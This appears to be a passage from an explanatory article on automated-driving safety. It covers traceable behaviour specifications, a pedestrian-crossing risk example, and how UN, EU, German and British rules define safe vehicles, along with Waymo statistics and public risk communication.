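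- **Risk treatment:** If the risk is too high, they set safety goals and choose measures. They state how much risk each measure has to remove and how reliably it has to work.

They repeat the steps until the remaining risk is low enough. They need a separate figure for reliability because a measure that sometimes fails removes less risk than planned, and one that acts wrongly can create new risk.

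Engineers apply the process to a behaviour specification in two rounds. They first ask whether the vehicle would be dangerous even if it did exactly what they specified. They then look at deviations from the specified behaviour, such as a failure to stop. The combined risk from both sources must stay below the accepted level.

In the paper's example, a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing is programmed to treat any pedestrian near the crossing as intending to use it, and to stop. This is safe as long as people walk on the marked area. But if a pedestrian crosses the road between the vehicle and the marking, the condition "near the crossing" is not met. The vehicle then keeps its speed, exactly as its developers specified, and may hit the pedestrian.

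Salem and colleagues used a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless vans in Berlin, each operating 22 hours a day, to show how engineers would evaluate this risk. They assumed that each van has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crossings, and that one in 3,000 of these ends in a fatal collision. The fleet would therefore cause one death a year over about 8 million operating hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

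The acceptance criterion is a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated driving must carry less risk than human driving. In Berlin, one pedestrian died at a crossing in the six years from 2006 to 2011. People drive about 8.6 billion kilometres a year there (the paper prints a figure a thousand times smaller, but its result requires billions), at an average of 24 km/h. The human rate is therefore 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour of driving. The imaginary fleet's rate is about 270 times higher, so the engineers have to change the specification. They add a requirement that the vehicle reliably detect whether pedestrians at crossings intend to cross.

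The comparison illustrates the method and is not evidence about real vehicles. Even the human figure is uncertain, because it is based on a single death and a second would have doubled it. Salem and colleagues also did not do everything the process requires. They calculated the gap between estimated and accepted risk, but the new requirement uses only the word "reliably" and gives no figure for how often detection may fail. They also did not estimate the risk from deviations.

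### Tracing a rule to its source

An assumption about where people cross made the rules for the crossing dangerous. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, published later in 2024, Salem, Nolte and colleagues presented a way to record such assumptions together with the rules. In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and their relations that software can use to draw conclusions.

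The method separates what people expect of a vehicle from what developers require of it. The expectations, which Salem and colleagues call "norm behaviour", come from law, ethics and society. They apply to traffic in general and may be vague or contradictory. Experts interpret them and resolve the conflicts for a particular scenario to define the requirements, called "target behaviour".

Salem and colleagues started with section 26 of the German road traffic regulations, which requires drivers to let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use a crossing. Following the method German lawyers use to analyse a case, they posed the legal question, set out the conditions of the rule, checked them against the scenario and stated the result. The law does not define a foreseeable intention to cross, so they treated a pedestrian's position near the crossing as enough and recorded this as their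 own assumption.

They then translated the analysis into formal facts and rules. A crossing counts as valid if the vehicle is near it and detects the road marking and the blue sign. If a pedestrian is also nearby, the rules treat the pedestrian as intending to cross and require the vehicle to stop. A program called a reasoner applies the rules to a scenario and checks that they do not contradict one another. Each conclusion remains linked to the legal text and the assumption behind it.

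When a pedestrian was at the crossing, the reasoner correctly concluded that the vehicle must stop. When the pedestrian stood between the vehicle and the crossing, it concluded that the vehicle should drive on, which would have led to contact. The legal analysis required stopping in both scenarios because it counted both positions as near the crossing. The formal rules contained no contradictions, but they were wrong because they divided the road into zones and counted only one of the two positions as near.

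Salem and colleagues corrected the rule so that the pedestrian's exact position no longer mattered. This is consistent with German court decisions, which have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross beside the marking. But the vehicle now stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people only waiting for a friend. The correction increases safety but reduces mobility, the same trade-off as with the parked cars. Salem and colleagues suggested adding further clues, such as the pedestrian's posture.

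The links to the sources made it easy to find and change the faulty assumption. The example is weaker evidence that the method uncovers unknown gaps, since *Risk Management Core* had already described the same dangerous variation. The example also covers only two scenarios and one section of the traffic regulations, along with that section's administrative guideline. People had to model each scenario by hand, and it is still unclear whether the method would work for a whole city.

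### Objections and replies

Safety, mobility and comfort have no common unit, so combining them into a single total may hide more than it explains. Even different kinds of harm are hard to add up. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out weighing victims against one another in unavoidable accidents, or distinguishing between them by age or sex. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem and colleagues respond by allowing several acceptance criteria side by side, so that engineers can judge the same risk against each of them. They also follow the researcher Noah Goodall, who argued that assessing risks always leads to some recommended action, whereas rules may conflict and leave no recommendation. But they only outline the step in which engineers weigh different kinds of risk, and leave society to decide how. The lack of a common unit therefore remains a problem, although the process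 shows at which point someone has to make the judgement.

People also disagree about what they want from a vehicle. Passengers may want it to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early. The ontology-based method lets developers record both wishes and settle the conflict for each scenario, where the facts are clearer than in a general debate. Experts make the decision, and the method has no rule for whose wishes should prevail.

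The group proposes public participation to address this gap, but the round table achieved it only in part. Its listed members came from vehicle makers, suppliers, ministries and research institutes, and included no organisation representing pedestrians. Nolte's working group acknowledged that research was still at an early stage on how to put value-based development into practice and whether it makes people more willing to accept automated vehicles.

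Developers can document a choice well and still choose badly, as the faulty crossing rule shows. Salem and colleagues accept this, and distinguish between checking that rules are consistent, which software can do, and checking that they are right, which takes experts. They add that no specification can cover everything that happens in open traffic, and cite a 2018 paper led by Nolte for the point that engineers can reduce the resulting risk but not eliminate it. They consider written assumptions useful because others can challenge them and data from vehicles on the road can prove them wrong.

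This benefit depends on whether manufacturers are willing to write down their assumptions. A company that records how much risk to pedestrians it accepted in return for shorter journeys may have to defend that record after an accident. Nolte's working group therefore asked for legal certainty for developers who document such trade-offs.

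## What "safe" means in engineering, law and public debate

Unless the law allows trade-offs between safety and mobility, developers who document them take a legal risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, examined whether the UN, EU, German and British rules allow such trade-offs. Six of the seven authors work at the Braunschweig institute, and the seventh, Hans Steege, belongs to an institute of economics and law in Stuttgart. They wrote the review as part of ATLAS-L4.

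Their argument starts from the same conflict between safety and mobility as the parked-car case. Developers can make a vehicle more and more cautious, but it stops being useful long before the risk reaches zero. Anyone who wants automated vehicles on the road therefore has to accept some residual risk. A law requiring that these vehicles endanger nobody amounts to a ban if authorities take it literally.

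### Absolute and relative safety

Nolte and colleagues call a notion of safety absolute if it means no risk at all, and relative if it means a low enough risk. The engineers' definition, the absence of unreasonable risk, is relative, whereas the everyday meaning tends to be absolute. The review quotes the Cambridge Dictionary, which describes a safe person as "not in danger or at risk".

A relative notion of safety needs a risk acceptance criterion. A rule can state this criterion explicitly, for example as a maximum number of deaths per million hours of driving, or leave it implicit, so that readers have to infer it from, for instance, a ban on endangering people "beyond the general risk" of local traffic.

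UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) covers Level 3 systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers Level 4. Both require manufacturers to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning a risk higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Both also mention residual risks, and the UN regulation requires the vehicle to avoid only collisions that are foreseeable and preventable. The review therefore classes both regulations' concepts of safety as clearly relative.

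It still finds gaps in both regulations. Neither defines risk or the kinds of harm that count, so it is unclear how a manufacturer should account for anything beyond accident statistics. Unlike the EU regulation, the UN regulation does not tie the comparison with human drivers to the conditions the system is built for. The EU regulation, however, defines functional safety without limiting it to electrical and electronic systems, so the term, read literally, covers dangers of every origin.

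### The German regulation

Germany allowed Level 4 vehicles in 2021 by amending its Road Traffic Act. The transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) set out the details in its 2022 regulation on approving and operating such vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV).

Several passages in it sound absolute. Under section 4(1), the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a permit only if the vehicle neither impairs "the safety and ease of road traffic" nor endangers life and limb. Under section 6(1), the authority must revoke the permit if a danger to life or limb "cannot be ruled out", but nobody can rule out such a danger for any vehicle, with or without a driver.

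Section 14(3) concerns an automated vehicle in a "minimal risk condition", usually meaning it can no longer continue and has stopped in the least dangerous place it could reach. A qualified person, the technical supervisor, normally has to find out why it stopped before it may drive on. But if the stopped vehicle endangers the safety and ease of traffic, someone must remove it from the road "immediately" and investigate afterwards. Nolte and colleagues consider this contradictory because a stopped vehicle always carries some risk, even on a hard shoulder, so the rule, read literally, would require removing it every time.

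The contradiction disappears if "minimal" only means "lower than the alternatives". Wolfgang Kröger of ETH Zurich and Leon Johann Brettin, a co-author of the review, use the term this way in *Automated vehicles*. A vehicle that stops in a motorway lane may have had no better option and still be in an unacceptable place. On this reading, the German rule lacks a threshold above which the remaining risk requires removal.

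The word "immediately" also poses a practical problem. Kröger and Brettin collected almost 30 reasons why a vehicle may have to stop, and worked through five of them step by step with up to eight experts. They point out that moving a stopped vehicle can be more dangerous than leaving it, because the remote operator may lose the connection halfway or the damaged vehicle may swerve into the next lane. In some cases, both staying and moving are unacceptable, and they suggest that vehicles should perhaps not drive where they cannot stop acceptably. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also sees a need for clarification, and in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) it calls for a workable reading of the duty, in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles.

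Other parts of the AFGBV set relative standards. Under section 9(2), the authority that approves an operating area considers whether the vehicle would endanger people significantly more than usual local traffic does. According to one annex, the vehicle cannot avoid every collision, and tests must be able to show that it is safer than vehicles with human drivers. Depending on the passage, a manufacturer may therefore have to show that there is no danger, not significantly more danger than usual, or less danger than with human drivers.

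The review also found that the AFGBV refers to the wrong technical standard in places. At intersections, for example, the vehicle must keep a time to collision of more than three seconds. Manufacturers may deviate from this after a systematic safety evaluation, and the regulation presumes that the evaluation is up to date if they follow ISO 26262. But a vehicle can pull out too close to another one without any electronic fault, and ISO 21448 is the standard that covers this hazard.

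### How lawyers might read it

Lawyers may object that nobody applies a regulation this literally. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), the German parliament's research service, pointed out that lawyers interpreting a German rule consider its purpose and its drafters' written explanations. A regulation on approving automated vehicles can hardly be meant to ban them. Section 3(8), which the review does not discuss, requires the vehicle to weigh risks, which would make little sense if the law allowed none. The German word for "immediately", *unverzüglich*, means "without culpable delay" in law, which leaves time to organise a safe removal.

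The legal difference between danger and risk also suggests that a ban on endangering people need not cover every residual risk. The review cites a German legal definition of risk as harm that is "theoretically possible, but practically unlikely". This argument works better for section 4(1) than for section 6(1), where "cannot be ruled out" seems to include unlikely harm too.

Nolte and colleagues accept that some passages may leave room for trade-offs, but they doubt whether this reading would hold and think it may take court cases to settle the question. By then the manufacturer will already have designed the vehicle. The literal reading is unlikely to prevail, but the criticism does not depend on it, because a manufacturer already has a problem if it cannot tell which standard an authority will apply.

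It is less clear how much the wording has delayed automated driving. In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages evaluated studies and industry statements and identified the lack of internationally harmonised rules and standards as the biggest obstacle, because manufacturers cannot sell enough vehicles in Germany alone. The association of German transport companies considers the AFGBV's requirements for the vehicle and the driving task sufficient. By spring 2026 the authority had approved about 250 test vehicles for Levels 3 and 4, but no company had moved a Level 4 pilot project into regular operation, so manufacturers had had little chance to learn how authorities interpret the rules.

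The review favoured the British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024. Under this act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low. The German act requires compliance with traffic rules without mentioning a tolerance, so on a literal reading a vehicle could lose its permit over a single violation. The British act also mentions inconvenience to the public. Its detailed regulations were still missing, however, and the review considered it too early for a final judgement.

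Nolte and colleagues recommended that regulators remove the contradictions, consider a wider range of harms, and choose wording that encourages developers to record the reasons for their trade-offs.

### Changes in 2026

A law of 12 May 2026 amended the AFGBV, but sections 4(1), 6(1) and 14(3) still use the absolute wording, and section 9(2) still uses the relative wording. A government bill from January 2026 would replace "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in the Road Traffic Act. This would simplify the names for levels of automation but would not clarify what "safe" means.

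On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They also need audited safety management and must monitor and report how their vehicles perform in traffic, according to UN News (2026). In March, a co-chair of the working group explained that the drafts relied more on the safety argument and on monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date, though only in an AI-generated summary.

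The UN rules keep the relative notion of safety and extend it to vehicles that need no driver. They do not correct the AFGBV, but they could make it less important, because the EU generally adopts UN vehicle regulations and German lawmakers intended their 2021 act to bridge the time until harmonised European rules existed. Germany also requires a separate approval for each operating area, for which the authority applies the relative test in section 9(2).

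### As safe as which drivers?

The relative rules all compare automated vehicles with human drivers, but not all with the same kind of driver. The last row of the table comes from the January draft of the new UN rules, as described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

| Rule | Standard of comparison | Required result |
|---|---|---|
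| UN No. 157 and EU 2022/1426 | A competently and carefully driven vehicle | No higher risk |
| AFGBV, section 9(2) | Usual local traffic | No significant extra danger |
| AFGBV, Annex 1 | Vehicles with human drivers | Greater safety |
| British act of 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | At least equal safety |
| UN draft, January 2026 | A competent and careful human driver | At least equal performance |

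Average accident rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or speeding, so a vehicle can have fewer accidents than average and still drive worse than a careful, sober person. The careful driver is the stricter standard, but manufacturers have to estimate how such drivers would perform because accident statistics do not record them separately. National averages also combine different types of road. Motorways have fewer accidents per kilometre than city streets, so an automated motorway truck would compare well with a national average even if it drove no better than other trucks on the same route.

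Total injuries can also fall while injuries to one group rise. In an invented example, human drivers in a city injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, while automated vehicles would injure 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. The total falls by half, but pedestrians are worse off, even though they neither bought the vehicles nor ride in them.

Waymo has published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis in the US up to June 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Over that distance, this is strong evidence that the cars are involved in fewer injury crashes on the roads Waymo uses, even though the company did the analysis itself and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

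The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the national rate would predict only about three deaths over this distance, and a single crash would noticeably change the comparison. An overall average also cannot show whether pedestrians benefit as much as passengers, or how the cars would perform in places Waymo does not serve.

Automated vehicles can fail without injuring anyone. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so injury statistics would not include these events. Traffic violations and disruption are among the harms that Nolte and colleagues found in the British act.

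Waymo's result also shows how much the German standards differ. If a fleet in Germany had 18 injury crashes where human drivers have 100, it would probably pass the test in section 9(2), but under a literal reading of section 6(1), the authority would still have to revoke its permit.

Researchers disagree about how to account for harms other than injuries. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman and William Widen argued that developers should look beyond net harm and proposed a broader concept of "loss" that covers negative effects on society and the death of animals. Nolte and colleagues share the aim but consider the new term unnecessary. They would count any violation of people's values, including a loss of mobility, as harm and keep the usual definition of risk.

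### Talking about risk in public

In the handbook chapter *Safety and Risk: Why Their Definitions Matter*, lead author Salem and co-authors including Nolte, Maurer and Jason Millar develop this link between harm and values. They advise discussing safety and risk together, because people who are promised zero risk may lose trust after the first deaths.

The review cites some supporting earlier research, which suggests that people accept certain risks if they see enough benefit, but that their willingness can also depend on how professionals talk about the risks. A 2023 report from the University of Warwick recommends tailoring messages to each audience and making people aware of what autonomous systems cannot do.

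Nolte, Fleischer and others brought the question of what "safe" means to lawyers in a two-part article in the traffic-law journal NZV, "Anmerkungen zu Sicherheit und Risiken autonomer Straßenfahrzeuge" ("Remarks on the safety and risks of autonomous road vehicles"). Kröger and Brettin cite it for the idea that words such as "safety", "risk" and "risk acceptance" are "open signifiers", which different groups understand differently but which can still bring those groups together. For example, an engineer, a lawyer and a passenger can all agree that a vehicle must be safe, and discover only after an accident that they meant different things. The idea goes back to a talk Fleischer gave to Maurer's group in 2023.

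Open terms are also useful because they let people start working together before they agree on the details, and let courts apply a law to technology its drafters did not foresee. A precise definition is less flexible but provides more certainty, which matters most to manufacturers that have to design vehicles years in advance.

Two papers from 2026 cite this work. Kröger and Brettin cite the handbook chapter for the engineering view of safety and *Risk Management Core* as a framework for analysing risk. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* cites the NZV article on communication problems between the groups involved in developing a vehicle. Both papers have authors from Nolte's institute, so they are weak evidence of wider influence. Kröger, however, is from outside the institute and has proposed numerical targets to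 supplement general requirements such as the absence of unreasonable risk.

Road safety policy often uses absolute language on purpose. Vision Zero, which Sweden adopted in 1997, aims for a road system in which nobody dies or suffers serious injury. Such a target can drive improvement in a way that a comparison with human drivers cannot. If every vehicle were only as safe as today's drivers, about 2,800 people would still die on German roads each year. But regulators need not make a long-term target a condition for approval. They can approve a vehicle that is safe enough now and still expect its manufacturer to keep reducing the risk.

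Confusing the two notions can also make public statements misleading. Frank (2025) wrote in *KI im Straßenverkehr*, an article on AI and Vision Zero in a magazine of the German accident insurers, that truly autonomous driving was still not safely possible. This is correct in the absolute sense, but human driving is not absolutely safe either. Waymo's figures are evidence against the claim in the relative sense, unless "truly autonomous" means able to drive anywhere.

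However, talking openly about risk may put people off. A company that speaks of expected deaths could lose customers to a competitor that simply promises safety. If the public rejected vehicles that are safer than human drivers, more people would die. The review does not measure how people react to such messages, so the case for openness rests mainly on a plausible argument about trust. People's reactions may also depend on whether they are also told how many deaths human drivers cause.
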